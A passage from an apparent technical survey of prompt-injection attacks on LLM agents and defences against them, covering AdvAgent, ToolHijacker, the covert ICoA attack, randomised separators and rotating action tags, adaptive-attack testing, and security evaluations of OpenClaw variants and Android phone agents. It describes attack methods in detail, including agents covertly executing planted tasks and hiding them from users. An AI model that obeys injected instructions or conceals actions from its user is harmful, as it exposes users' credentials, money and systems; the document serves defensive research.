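The exact wording still matters, and an attacker can improve it by trial and error. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) automated this against SeeAct, a web agent they ran on GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5. Their attacker cannot see the agent's code, weights or output probabilities, but can edit a web page's code, hide text in parts that a browser does not display, and observe how the agent responds.

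GPT-4 first wrote ten injections for each training task. The researchers ran the agent on them and recorded which ones worked. They then trained a small open model to write injections like the successful ones, and trained it further on the contrast between successes and failures. The second stage raised the success rate on GPT-4V from 69.5% to 97.5%. The model had to learn small differences, since changing a single pronoun could make a failed injection succeed.

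An attempt counted as a success if, at one step, the agent typed the attacker's chosen value into the right field, for example one company's name instead of another's when buying shares. The agent did not have to complete the purchase, and it would have typed something into that field anyway. By this measure, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on GPT-4V and 99.8% on Gemini. It still succeeded at least 88.8% of the time on Gemini against three defences that add warnings or separators to the prompt, or repeat the instructions.

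The attacker in *AdvAgent* has no inside knowledge but has other advantages. Training used ten injections for each of 240 tasks, which implies about 2,400 test runs on the target agent. The researchers also placed each injection just after the element they expected the agent to choose. When they moved it in front of that element, the average success rate on GPT-4V fell to 71.0%, and the rate on financial sites fell to 26.0%. They put the injections in the page's own code, and someone who controls a broker's website has simpler ways to cheat its customers. The method would be more worrying if it worked from comments or reviews that any visitor can post.

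Injections that had worked on GPT-4V worked on Gemini only 18.0% of the time, although training directly on Gemini raised the rate to nearly 100%. So even when an injection is readable text, its success can depend on the model, but an attacker with an account can still test what works on the product itself.

### A tool description that wins every time

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, study a "no-box" setting, where the attacker has even less access and cannot query the target at all. The attacker publishes a malicious tool on an open platform and wants agents to choose it for a common task, such as checking the weather. The attacker knows the task and has the platform's public templates for describing a tool, but doesn't know how users will phrase the task. The attacker also can't see the other tools in the agent's library, the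 program that searches the library, or the model.

An agent with thousands of tools usually picks one in two steps. A search program finds the few tools whose descriptions are most similar to the user's request, and the model then chooses among them. The ToolHijacker attack therefore splits the description of the attacker's tool into two parts. One part resembles likely user requests, so that the search finds the tool, and the other gets the model to choose it. The researchers wrote both parts using their own stand-in system, with five invented requests per task and a handful of invented tools.

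The attack needed both parts to work reliably. In one test, the full description succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 5% for the first part alone and 63% for the second alone. Ordinary prompt injections did much worse, mostly because the search never returned them.

The researchers tried two versions of the attack. In one, a language model rewrote the description and a stand-in model tested each draft. The other used gradients from an open Llama model. The table shows average success rates, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

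| Benchmark and method | Four open Llama models | Four closed Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, rewriting | 97.2% | 91.1% |
| MetaTool, gradients | 98.7% | 88.8% |
| ToolBench, rewriting | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| ToolBench, gradients | 94.6% | 83.1% |

The closed models resisted the attack slightly better, but this is weak evidence that secrecy protects them. The gap was widest when the attacker computed the description on a Llama model, and every open target was also a Llama model. A closed model from the same family as the attacker's stand-in might have done as badly as the open ones. With rewriting, the gap on ToolBench almost disappeared.

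Success here meant only that the model named the malicious tool. Any harm would depend on what the tool did once the agent called it. The researchers also ran the closed models in a test system rather than attacking finished products. Even so, the attack is a problem for defences that look for planted commands. Shi and colleagues tested it against StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in outside data, and it still succeeded in 87% to nearly 100% of cases. They attribute this to the lack of obvious instructions in the tool's description, which reads like that of a useful tool.

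### Hiding the attack from the user

In *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026), Lee and colleagues compared injections on AgentDojo. They used 949 pairs, each combining a harmless user task with an attack goal, across banking, Slack, travel and office work. They ran each attack on two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B, and two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted task in the simulated environment. The researchers called a success covert if GPT-4o judged that the agent's final reply did not reveal the attack. An agent's last message tends to describe whatever it did last, so an agent that returns to the user's task after the attack often leaves the attack out. The researchers' own attack, ICoA, presents the planted task as a request from the user and tells the agent to resume its original work afterwards.

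The table gives ICoA's success rate, with the covert share of all attempts in brackets.

| Defence | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% (36.0%) | 32.5% (23.8%) | 38.5% (17.9%) | 47.8% (38.5%) |
| Filter that blocks suspicious content | 12.4% (7.6%) | 7.5% (5.2%) | 9.1% (6.0%) | 6.6% (4.6%) |
| Warning to ignore planted instructions | 56.9% (21.0%) | 31.6% (21.5%) | 32.2% (15.6%) | 31.0% (26.3%) |
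| Markers around outside data | 56.3% (36.6%) | 37.1% (26.8%) | 36.3% (15.4%) | 47.8% (40.2%) |
| Repeating the user's request | 41.3% (33.5%) | 16.9% (11.9%) | 18.2% (15.6%) | 35.6% (31.1%) |
| Checking each tool call against the task | 11.2% (10.8%) | 5.2% (4.1%) | 4.0% (3.0%) | 20.2% (17.9%) |

The filter and the check on tool calls helped far more than changes to the prompt. Markers around outside data hardly helped, and on Llama the attack worked better with them than without them.

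A bare instruction with no framing succeeded in only 2.7% to 3.9% of undefended cases, compared with ten out of ten for Li and colleagues. The two settings differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a form on a shop page seems to belong to a shopping task, while an order to change a password does not seem to belong in a question about spending. The framing that closes this gap is also plain language. Adding only text telling the agent to return to its work raised the bare instruction's success rate on Qwen from 3.1% to 22.6%.

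The study assumes that the attacker cannot see the system prompt or the tool definitions. However, ICoA addresses the agent in the user's name, which the researchers took from the system prompt. An attacker targeting a particular person would usually know the name, but one who plants the same text for many strangers would not. The study's main results do not show how much the name contributed.

### Newer closed models

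The newest closed models resist prompt injection much better than GPT-4o-mini, which came out in 2024. The best figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison from Anthropic's July 2026 card, which gives the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts.

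| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the security firm Gray Swan made the test and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test included. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

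Developers choose their own tests, and the choice can change the ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for attacks hidden in outside content as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna did best of the three in OpenAI's tests and worst in Anthropic's comparison. Some developers published much less. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found no injection results in Google's documents for Gemini 3.

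The number of attempts matters as well. A single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured figure was 20.0%, so attacks evidently fail in some scenarios however often the attacker tries, and succeed after fewer attempts in others. Repeated attempts still made the attacker more than six times as likely to succeed, and anyone who can post text on many pages gets many attempts.

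In June, after 6,000 injection attempts had failed in a challenge, Willison (2026) credited the work that developers put into training their models. He still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

### Training, safeguards and secrecy

Training could explain these improvements, but keeping the models closed can't. The Claude and GPT models in Anthropic's comparison are all closed, yet the weakest let through about 22 times as many attacks as the strongest.

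Safeguards outside the model matter too. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. All three tests used the same closed model. The agent's task can matter even more. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that on a graphical interface without safeguards, an attacker got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

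In Lee and colleagues' tests, ICoA worked almost as well on closed models as on open-weight ones. Without defences, it succeeded in an average of 43.9% of cases on the two open-weight models and 43.2% on the two closed ones. Two models of each kind are too few for a general conclusion, and the four also differ in size, age and training. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require attacking the same model with and without access to its weights.

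Private weights do hinder attacks that compute injections from a model's weights. Xu and colleagues also computed injections on an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, and tried them on SeeAct. None produced the exact action the attacker wanted when SeeAct ran on GPT-4V or Gemini. But injections adapted from an earlier handwritten attack, which needed no weights, succeeded 45.4% of the time on GPT-4V and 25.0% on Gemini.

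## Randomised prompt formats and rotating action schemes

Anyone who downloads a public harness learns the exact format in which its agents write actions. A developer could make that knowledge less useful by generating part of the format at random for each session. Programmers tried the same idea on databases more than 20 years ago, and it worked well, but for a reason that only partly applies to language models.

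### A secret number in database commands

Many websites build database commands, written in a language called SQL, from text that visitors type. A login page, for example, inserts the visitor's name into a prepared command that looks up the account. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, such as a condition that is always true, and logs in without a password.

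Boyd and Keromytis, in *SQLrand* (2004), proposed adding a secret random number to every SQL keyword in the program's own commands. If the number is 123, a command that averages students' ages begins like this:

select123 gender, avg123 (age) from123 cs101.students where123 dept = …

A proxy, a small program between the website and the database, checks the keywords, removes the numbers and passes on ordinary SQL. An attacker who doesn't know the number can only type plain keywords, which the proxy can't parse, so it rejects the command.

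The defence stopped injections into a sample application and two real ones, the bulletin board phpBB and the content manager PHP-Nuke. The proxy added an average of 0.18 to 0.32 milliseconds to each query, and about 6.5 milliseconds at worst.

Adding a secret number to command keywords works because the website's program copies the visitor's text without interpreting it, so it never adds the number to an attacker's keywords. Keromytis's *Randomized Instruction Sets and Runtime Environments* describes this kind of randomisation as a way to separate code from data. A language model has no such separation, because it reads the developer's instructions and the attacker's text together and then writes the command itself.

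The phpBB test also showed that the application itself could leak the secret number. By default, phpBB showed visitors the database query whenever a search returned nothing. A rejected injection returned nothing, so phpBB displayed the query with the secret number in it, which the attacker could then use in another injection.

### Guessing a key one byte at a time

SQLrand adapted an earlier defence called instruction-set randomisation, which scrambles a program's machine instructions with a secret key. Code that an attacker injects without the key turns into nonsense when the computer unscrambles it, and the program usually crashes.

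The key is often at least 32 bits long, and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion values. However, Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005) found in *Where's the FEEB?* that an attacker could guess it in pieces, because some useful instructions are only one byte long and a server behaves differently when the guess for that byte is right. In the simplest case, finding a 32-bit key takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. The researchers recovered 100 bytes of a longer key, enough to start a computer worm, in just over six minutes.

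The researchers attacked a server they had built with a suitable flaw, and they had to weaken the randomisation system, RISE, because the original used different keys for different processes. They note that their technique would not work directly against SQLrand. Their main remedy was to choose a new key after every crash, although an attacker could then keep the server busy restarting.

RISE was also vulnerable to attacks that inject only data, as Barrantes and Weiss (2006) report in *Known/Chosen Key Attacks against Software Instruction Set Randomization*, and no choice of key would fix this. An attacker who can get a program to misuse its own valid instructions doesn't need to write new ones. A plain-language prompt injection similarly gets an agent to misuse its own valid actions.

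### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) applied randomisation to prompts in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*. Developers often put outside text between fixed markers, such as curly brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the markers can include a closing bracket in that text, so that whatever follows it seems to come from the developer.

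Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA) changes the markers, which the researchers call separators, with every request:

1. It picks a pair of separators at random from a list. A pair might be a row of symbols around the word BEGIN and the same row around END.
2. It puts the user's input between them.
3. It picks a system prompt at random from a set of templates.
4. It writes the chosen separators into that prompt, so that the model knows where the input starts and stops.
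5. It joins the prompt and the wrapped input and sends them to the model.

The researchers started with 100 separators and tested them on variants of their 20 strongest attacks. They kept 20 separators that let through fewer than 20% of these attacks, and had a language model write variations on the best ones. This produced 84 separators that each let through at most 10%, and no more than 5% on average. Separators of ten or more ordinary characters with an explicit label worked best. Those made of emoji always let through at least 10% of attacks, perhaps because the model treated them as decoration.

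### The chance of a breach

Wang and colleagues estimate the success rate of an attacker who has the whole list of n separators and guesses one per attempt as

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p̄

where p̄ is the average chance that an attack works even though the guess was wrong. With 100 separators and p̄ = 5%, P is 5.95%. With 1,000 separators and p̄ = 1%, it is about 1.1%.

If an attacker doesn't have the list, the formula's first term drops out, leaving 4.95% in the 100-separator example. Keeping the list secret therefore reduces the risk by only one percentage point. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from attacks that work with any separator, which a longer list doesn't prevent.

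The estimate may also be too low, because an attacker with the list could paste all 84 end markers into one text, and one of them would be right. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a cluttered text would fool a model, but Chang and colleagues' injections with markers from several model families worked better than plain text. A developer could prevent this attack by generating a new random separator each time instead of drawing from a list. Ji and colleagues describe a related framework, FATH, that labels text from different sources with hash-based tags.

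### Twelve kinds of attack on four models

The researchers tested PPA with 1,200 attacks of 12 kinds, running each attack five times on each of four models. The agent's only job was to summarise a text, and an attack succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction instead, for example by explaining how to make a salad. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives success rates for five of the 12 kinds and for all 12 combined.

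| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special characters that change how the model reads the prompt | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| A random-looking string at the end | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A false claim that the task is finished | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 2.2% | 4.4% | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| A request to play an unrestricted character | 3.4% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 10.0% |
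| All 12 kinds | 1.83% | 1.92% | 8.17% | 4.28% |

Attacks that depend on special characters almost stopped working on all four models. On Llama, role-playing requests still worked a third of the time, which is plausible because they don't need to imitate or close a separator.

These results do not show how much the randomness helped. Wang and colleagues report no success rates for the same attacks without PPA, and they did not test using one good separator for every request. None of the 1,200 attacks was an attempt to guess the current separator, so a fixed separator might have done just as well.

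The wording of the system prompt strongly affected how many attacks succeeded. In a separate test of five wordings on GPT-3.5, 21.24% of attacks succeeded with the best wording and 94.55% with the worst. The main test also used the best wording, but only 1.83% of attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded. The paper doesn't explain why the two results for the best wording differ, but the attacks in the wording test may have been harder to block.

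PPA also scored 97.68% on one public collection of attacks, second to the commercial filter Lakera Guard, and 99.40% on another, where it came first. It takes 0.06 milliseconds per request, while filters that run a model of their own take 30 to 500. Wang and colleagues say that PPA did not make answers to ordinary requests worse, but they give no figures. They leave other tasks and attacks adapted to PPA for future work.

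In Lee and colleagues' tests on agents with tools, putting fixed markers around outside data hardly reduced the success of a plain-language injection. Changing the markers each time presumably wouldn't have helped much either, because the injection didn't depend on them.

### A new tag for every session

The same idea could apply to the actions an agent writes. At the start of a session, the harness would generate a random tag and tell the model to include it in every tool call. The action parser would reject any call without the tag, and the harness would discard the tag when the session ended. Another version would give each tool a new random name.

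A developer who uses a hosted model could do either of these, but might not be able to change the rest of the format. The provider's server may turn the raw output into structured calls before the harness receives it, as happens with Codex.

No published experiment appears to have measured how rotating an agent's action scheme affects attacks that rely on it. The closest work is *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026), which includes a defence that disguises tool names and keeps a private record of the originals. That defence is meant to stop attackers from tampering with a tool's name, not from using a name they already know. The claims about rotation below are therefore inferences, supported in places by experiments on other questions.

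Suppose an attacker has trained an image patch that makes a model write one exact command, and that it succeeds 90% of the time when the action scheme is public and fixed. The developer then adds a random 16-bit tag, which has 65,536 possible values. The attacker has to build a guess at the tag into the patch, and the guess is right in one of every 65,536 sessions on average, so the success rate falls to 90% ÷ 65,536, or about 0.0014%. A second attacker describes the goal in plain language and succeeds 20% of the time.

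| Attack | Fixed, public scheme | New 16-bit tag each session |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | 90% | 0.0014% |
| Goal described in words | 20% | 20% |
| The better of the two | 90% | 20% |

The tag makes no difference to the second attacker, because the model itself adds it to the harmful call. Rotation therefore cuts the best available success rate from 90% to 20%, and a longer tag does not lower it further.

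A longer tag still helps against attacks that reach many people. If the patch appeared in a million sessions, it would succeed in about 14 of them. With a 64-bit tag, which is only 16 hexadecimal characters, it would almost never succeed. But the plain-language attack would succeed in about 200,000 of the same million sessions.

The parser checks the whole tag at once, so the attacker cannot find it one byte at a time, as is possible with instruction-set randomisation. But an agent under the attacker's control could try several tags in one session. The harness could end the session or generate a new tag after a few rejected calls, but an attacker could then interrupt the user's work by causing errors on purpose.

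### When rotation would matter most

How much rotation helps depends on how much better exact commands work than plain language. If plain language works better, rotation doesn't lower the attacker's best success rate, and this may be the case for many agents. In AgentHijack, exact commands caused the intended change in 20.3% of cases, while Lee and colleagues' plain-language attack succeeded in 32.5% to 55.4% of cases without defences. These figures come from different agents and goals, so they are only a rough guide.

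Rotation would be most useful for an open-weight model that strongly resists plain-language injections, because attackers could still use the weights to compute a patch. The newest closed models also resist these injections well, but attackers don't have the weights to compute a patch, so rotation would add less protection.

Even where plain-language attacks succeed more often, forcing an attacker to use plain language has some value, because a filter or a person can read the request.

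### What new names cost

This protection would not be worthwhile if unfamiliar tool names made the agent keep making mistakes. Several experiments have replaced tool names for other reasons, and their results suggest that the number of added mistakes depends on the model and can be close to zero.

*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) tested GradleFixer, an agent that repairs software projects that fail to build. It succeeded on the first attempt in 74.0% of cases with its normal tool names and 73.5% with generic labels. Masking keywords in the tools' descriptions lowered the rate to 63.4%, so a developer should rotate the names but leave the descriptions unchanged.

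*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced 15 tool names with numbered labels and kept the descriptions. Qwen 3 4B still chose the correct tool every time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 80% for the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, and from 73% to 47% for its pre-trained version. These are small models, and a larger one would probably do better.

Familiar names can also give a model false hints, which random names avoid. *Hammer* (2024) reports that models sometimes choose a function because its name resembles one from their training, even if the function now does something else. They may also keep using a parameter's old format after its description has changed.

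Randomised formats are likely to reduce performance most in models trained for one set of tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on fixed tools and then changed its environment, for example by giving tools random identifiers or renaming the field that holds a call's arguments. They found that agents trained on worked examples depended heavily on memorised names, while those trained by trial and error had learned more about what the tools did. Both did worse when their environment changed.

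New action names could be a problem for agents such as EvoCUA, whose makers trained it to control a computer through one fixed function. A required tag would probably disturb such a model less, because the actions it learnt to write would stay the same. Lv and colleagues also propose adding noise to tool names during training, which might prepare a model for a rotating scheme.

Changing the tag may also slow the agent slightly. A new tag near the beginning of the prompt could prevent the reuse of computation from earlier conversations, so it would be better to put it in a later message.

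### A key that the model can repeat

SQLrand's proxy could keep its key secret, but an agent's action scheme has to be in the model's prompt for the model to use it. The prompt printed in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) is typical. It lists the available tools and instructs the model to write a tool's name after the word "Action" and the details after "Action Input". Anyone who gets the model to repeat its prompt learns this format, and would also learn any randomised tag added to it.

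The main advantage of rotating tags over a fixed scheme is that a leaked tag stops working when the session ends. Aichberger and colleagues needed at least 20,000 training steps to produce an image patch that worked on new screens, so most sessions would end before an attacker could train one for a particular tag. A text attack is quicker, because an attacker's website could ask the agent for its tool list on one page and display a call with the right tag on the next.

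An agent that lists its tools on request might well obey a harmful request too, and then the attacker doesn't need the tag. The leak matters if the model refuses obviously harmful instructions but lists its tools when asked. Even then, the attacker must get the model to copy out the call.

Developers can also leak the tag by accident, as phpBB did with its key. An error message might quote the rejected call along with the correct format, or the agent might save a successful call in a public log or in notes that other people can read. Old logs are harmless if the tag changes with each session, but if the harness generates it only once, at installation, anyone who sees a single log entry can keep using the tag.

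### One attack for many tags

An attacker who knows that the tag changes could train for that. Instead of one fixed command, the training would use many prompts with different tags and ask the model for the right tag each time:

δ* = arg min (1/K) Σₖ L(M(I + δ, xₖ), sₖ*)

I, δ, M and L have the same meanings as in the earlier formula for image patches, xₖ is a prompt that contains the k-th tag, and sₖ* is the attacker's command with that tag. If the search succeeds, the patch makes the model copy the tag from its prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it, and the attack works on tags that were not used in training.

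It is unknown whether an image can make the model copy the tag, but related attacks suggest that it might. Aichberger and colleagues' patches worked on new requests and screens after being trained on enough examples, though the target text was always the same. Fu and colleagues' computed prompts made a model find personal details in a new conversation and copy them into a web address. Copying a tag from a known place in the prompt seems easier, and the model already does it for every legitimate call.

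The biggest difference between a rotating action scheme and SQLrand is that the attacker manipulates the same part of the agent that has access to the secret tag. A database injection could not look up SQLrand's secret number because nothing in the website's program would do so for it. If patches that exploit this difference work, a 64-bit tag is no better than a 16-bit one.

Random tool names might be harder for an attacker to deal with than a tag, because the model would have to find the right tool from its description before copying the name. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* offers suggestive evidence from an attempt to switch seven models from one tool to another by altering their internal calculations. The model wrote the full name of the intended tool in 187 to 209 of 210 attempts when the tools had readable names, but in at most two when they had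 numbered labels.

But the labels all began with the same characters, and the researchers point out that selecting this shared beginning still leaves the model to complete the label by itself. They also changed the model's calculations directly, which an attacker who can only place a picture on a web page cannot do. An attacker who trained specifically for names that change might do better.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

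A developer could easily overestimate the benefit of rotation by testing the new scheme only with attacks written for the old one, nearly all of which would fail. In the invented example, this test would show exact commands succeeding 65,536 times less often, even though the attacker's best option would succeed only 4.5 times less often.

Most tests of prompt injection defences have a milder form of this problem, because they insert different goals into fixed templates. One template in *AgentDojo* (2024) is written as an important message from the user that greets the model by name and ends with thanks. A defence can do well on familiar templates and still fail against an attacker who has studied how it works.

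An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Ji and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues got past 12 defences with such attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025.

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted that study's approach to compare their own defence with others. Their adaptive attacker knows the user's task and the whole defence, can see the agent's inputs and outputs, and can keep revising the injection. Other defences that had done very well against fixed templates let through 29.5% to 82.0% of these attacks. AttriGuard let through none of the fixed attacks and 6.6% of the adaptive ones on Gemini 2.5. He, Zhu and colleagues do not claim that it is unbreakable.

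AttriGuard tests each tool call before it goes ahead, without relying on a secret. It reruns the agent's current step with the outside text rewritten to be less commanding. The rewrite turns anything that looks like a function call into an ordinary sentence, changes "you should" to "the text states that", and weakens reasons that make an action seem necessary. If the agent no longer makes the same call, or one that serves the user's task equally well, AttriGuard blocks the original call. This roughly doubles the number of tokens the agent uses and lowers its success on ordinary tasks by about 3%. The method rewrites text, so it would need a different way to weaken a trained image.

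He and colleagues admit that such a well-informed attacker is unlikely in practice. Their definition would also give the attacker too much when testing a rotating scheme, because an attacker who can watch the agent's input can read the current tag. A fairer test would follow Kerckhoffs's principle and give the attacker the code, the weights and the method of generating tags, but not the current tag. The attacker could then train a patch on thousands of random tags, ask the agent for its tool list, or describe the goal in words. The developer would report the most successful attack and how often the agent still finished its ordinary tasks.

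## Open-source agent frameworks: what public code exposed and how it was repaired

Any attacker can read the harness of an open-source agent, so its developers have to follow Kerckhoffs's principle and make it secure without relying on secret code. Two studies from 2026 tested how well such agents hold up. One examined OpenClaw, a framework that several companies have turned into products, and the other attacked five agents that operate Android phones. Both found ordinary programming mistakes that a patch can remove. They also found that models tend to follow instructions in the text they read, a problem that no single patch has removed.

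### OpenClaw and its variants

OpenClaw lets a language model operate a computer. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously, receives messages from services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord, and passes them to an agent that can run commands, control a browser and work with files. Five Chinese companies offer their own versions. For example, Tencent's QClaw lets people control their PC from WeChat, and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw connects a web page to a copy of OpenClaw in the cloud or on the user's computer.

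Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and the five variants. The tests fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a break-in, from looking up network addresses to stealing passwords, moving to other computers and sending data out. MaxClaw carried out 16.0% of the test cases, OpenClaw 19.4%, ArkClaw 29.6%, KimiClaw 40.8%, AutoClaw 49.5% and QClaw 54.9%.

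Most of the tests measured whether an agent would carry out a harmful instruction, not whether a stranger could get that instruction to the agent through a web page or email, so these figures are not success rates for prompt injection. Many of the tests also involve tasks that system administrators do every day. KimiClaw failed one such test by displaying the computer's network addresses, but an agent that refused to do this would be useless for repairing a network connection.

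### The model and the framework

The ranking is weak evidence about the frameworks themselves, because they ran on different models. For example, QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V. However, Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw with two models, one of which KimiClaw also used. The table gives the number of tests that each combination of framework and model carried out.

| Category | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
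|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring networks and systems | 26 of 43 | 26 of 43 | 34 of 43 |
| Running malicious code | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Obtaining tools for an attack | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Moving to other computers | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Stealing credentials | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Sending data out | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All 13 categories | 40 of 205 | 50 of 205 | 84 of 205 |

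Changing the model added 10 successful attacks, while changing the framework added 34. Harmless-looking network commands don't account for the whole gap, because the totals without the first row are still 14, 24 and 50 out of 162.

The framework seems to have mattered more than the model here, but this is a single comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that KimiClaw uses tools more extensively, continues through more steps and runs under looser restrictions, but we can't tell from the totals how much each of these contributed. The evaluation had a little over 1,200 rounds, which suggests that each test was run about once, so a difference of two or three tests could easily be due to chance.

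KimiClaw also did better than OpenClaw in two categories when both used the same model. This may be partly because KimiClaw's web page rejects messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the path of a system password file.

QClaw did worst overall and carried out 80% of the tests that involved sending data out, even though Tencent runs it inside a security sandbox. A sandbox protects what is outside it, but the agent can still leak credentials kept inside if the network is open.

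### Bugs and disguised commands

OpenClaw's file tools should only access files in a workspace folder, but two tests reached files outside it. One used a path that led to the folders above it, and the other created a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tools do not properly check which file a path leads to. This is an ordinary bug, and the developers can fix it by finding the real file before deciding whether the agent may open it. Keeping the code secret would hardly have delayed an attacker, because both tricks are well known and take a minute to try.

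OpenClaw also printed secrets in full, including a private SSH key and an access token. A filter could mask anything that looks like a key, but it might miss a key that the model had encoded first.

In other tests, the researchers disguised a forbidden command by assembling it from variables or encoding it in Base64, a common way to write data as text. The model decoded the command and planned to run it. This weakness doesn't come from a faulty line of code, so it has no obvious patch. Developers can add known disguises to a keyword filter, but attackers can invent new ones.

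None of these attacks required the source code, because the researchers only had to give the agent instructions. Wang and colleagues add that OpenClaw has no dedicated safeguards for confidential data. Even if the product were closed, an attacker would discover this on the first attempt, but a firm deciding whether to install it might never find out.

A more reliable protection is to run the agent under a system account that has no permission to read the sensitive files. The operating system checks this permission when a program tries to open a file, after the command has been decoded and the symbolic link followed, so the disguise does not help.

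### Seven attacks on five Android agents

The Android agents run on a PC and control the phone through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool. At each step, the agent takes a screenshot on the phone, copies it to the PC, sends it to a vision-language model and turns the model's answer into a tap, a swipe or typed text.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, assumed that the user has installed a malicious app on the phone, but that the app cannot change the Android system, the agent or the model. They tried seven attacks, 20 times each, on AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each agent was vulnerable to at least six.

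The third column of the table is an inference from how each attack works.

| Attack | Result | Would hiding the agent's code have helped? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text too faint for people to see | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials | No | Increase the screenshot's contrast, a partial remedy |
| Text behind the screen's rounded corners | All five agents read it | No | Mask the corners |
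| Fake login screen | All five agents typed the password, 20 of 20 | No | Check which app is open before typing |
| Altered screenshot | Four agents, 19 or 20 of 20 | Brief delay | Send the image straight to the PC |
| Intercepted keyboard messages | Three agents, 20 of 20 | Some delay | Restrict which apps can receive them |
| Typed text read through the accessibility service | All five agents, 20 of 20 | No | Refuse the app this permission |
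| Commands hidden in typed text | Four agents, 20 of 20 | Some delay | Pass the text as data |

The first three attacks exploit the screen, so an attacker only has to know that the agent works from screenshots, which the product's description would normally reveal. The two tests with hidden text measured only whether the model could read it, and the faint text was a harmless sentence containing no instruction. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the question of how to word an effective instruction to other research.

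The accessibility attack does not depend on the agent's code either. Android passes text typed into any app to accessibility services, which mainly serve people who use screen readers. A malicious app can register as an accessibility service with the user's permission. The study's proposed defence covers shared memory and temporary files, so it would not stop this attack.

### Flaws that the researchers found in the code

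By reading the source code, Zhang and colleagues found out why the other three attacks worked on some agents but not others.

Four agents save each screenshot in a folder that other apps can use, then copy it to the PC 50 to 500 milliseconds later. A malicious app that checks the folder every 5 to 10 milliseconds has time to add text to the screenshot before the agent copies it.

AppAgent's public code contains the file names, but an app that can read the folder would see them anyway. The researchers' app predicts the next file name by watching new files appear and following the numbering. Keeping the code secret might therefore have delayed this attack by only one run of the agent.

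The keyboard attack needs no special permission, because Open-AutoGLM sends everything it types to AdbKeyboard, a separate program on the phone, as a broadcast that any app can receive. Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA do this only for characters that the normal typing command can't handle, such as Chinese ones. An attacker must know the broadcast's name, but AdbKeyboard is a public project, so closing Open-AutoGLM's code would not have hidden much.

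The most serious flaw lets text on the phone's screen run commands on the PC. When AppAgent's model outputs text to type, the harness adds it to a fixed ADB command and passes the whole line to the PC's shell. If the text contains a character that starts a new shell command, the PC runs whatever follows it.

AppAgent's developers gave the model an action that types text on a phone, but their action parser also let it run any program on the PC. A short list of permitted actions therefore protects an agent only if the parser cannot execute anything else.

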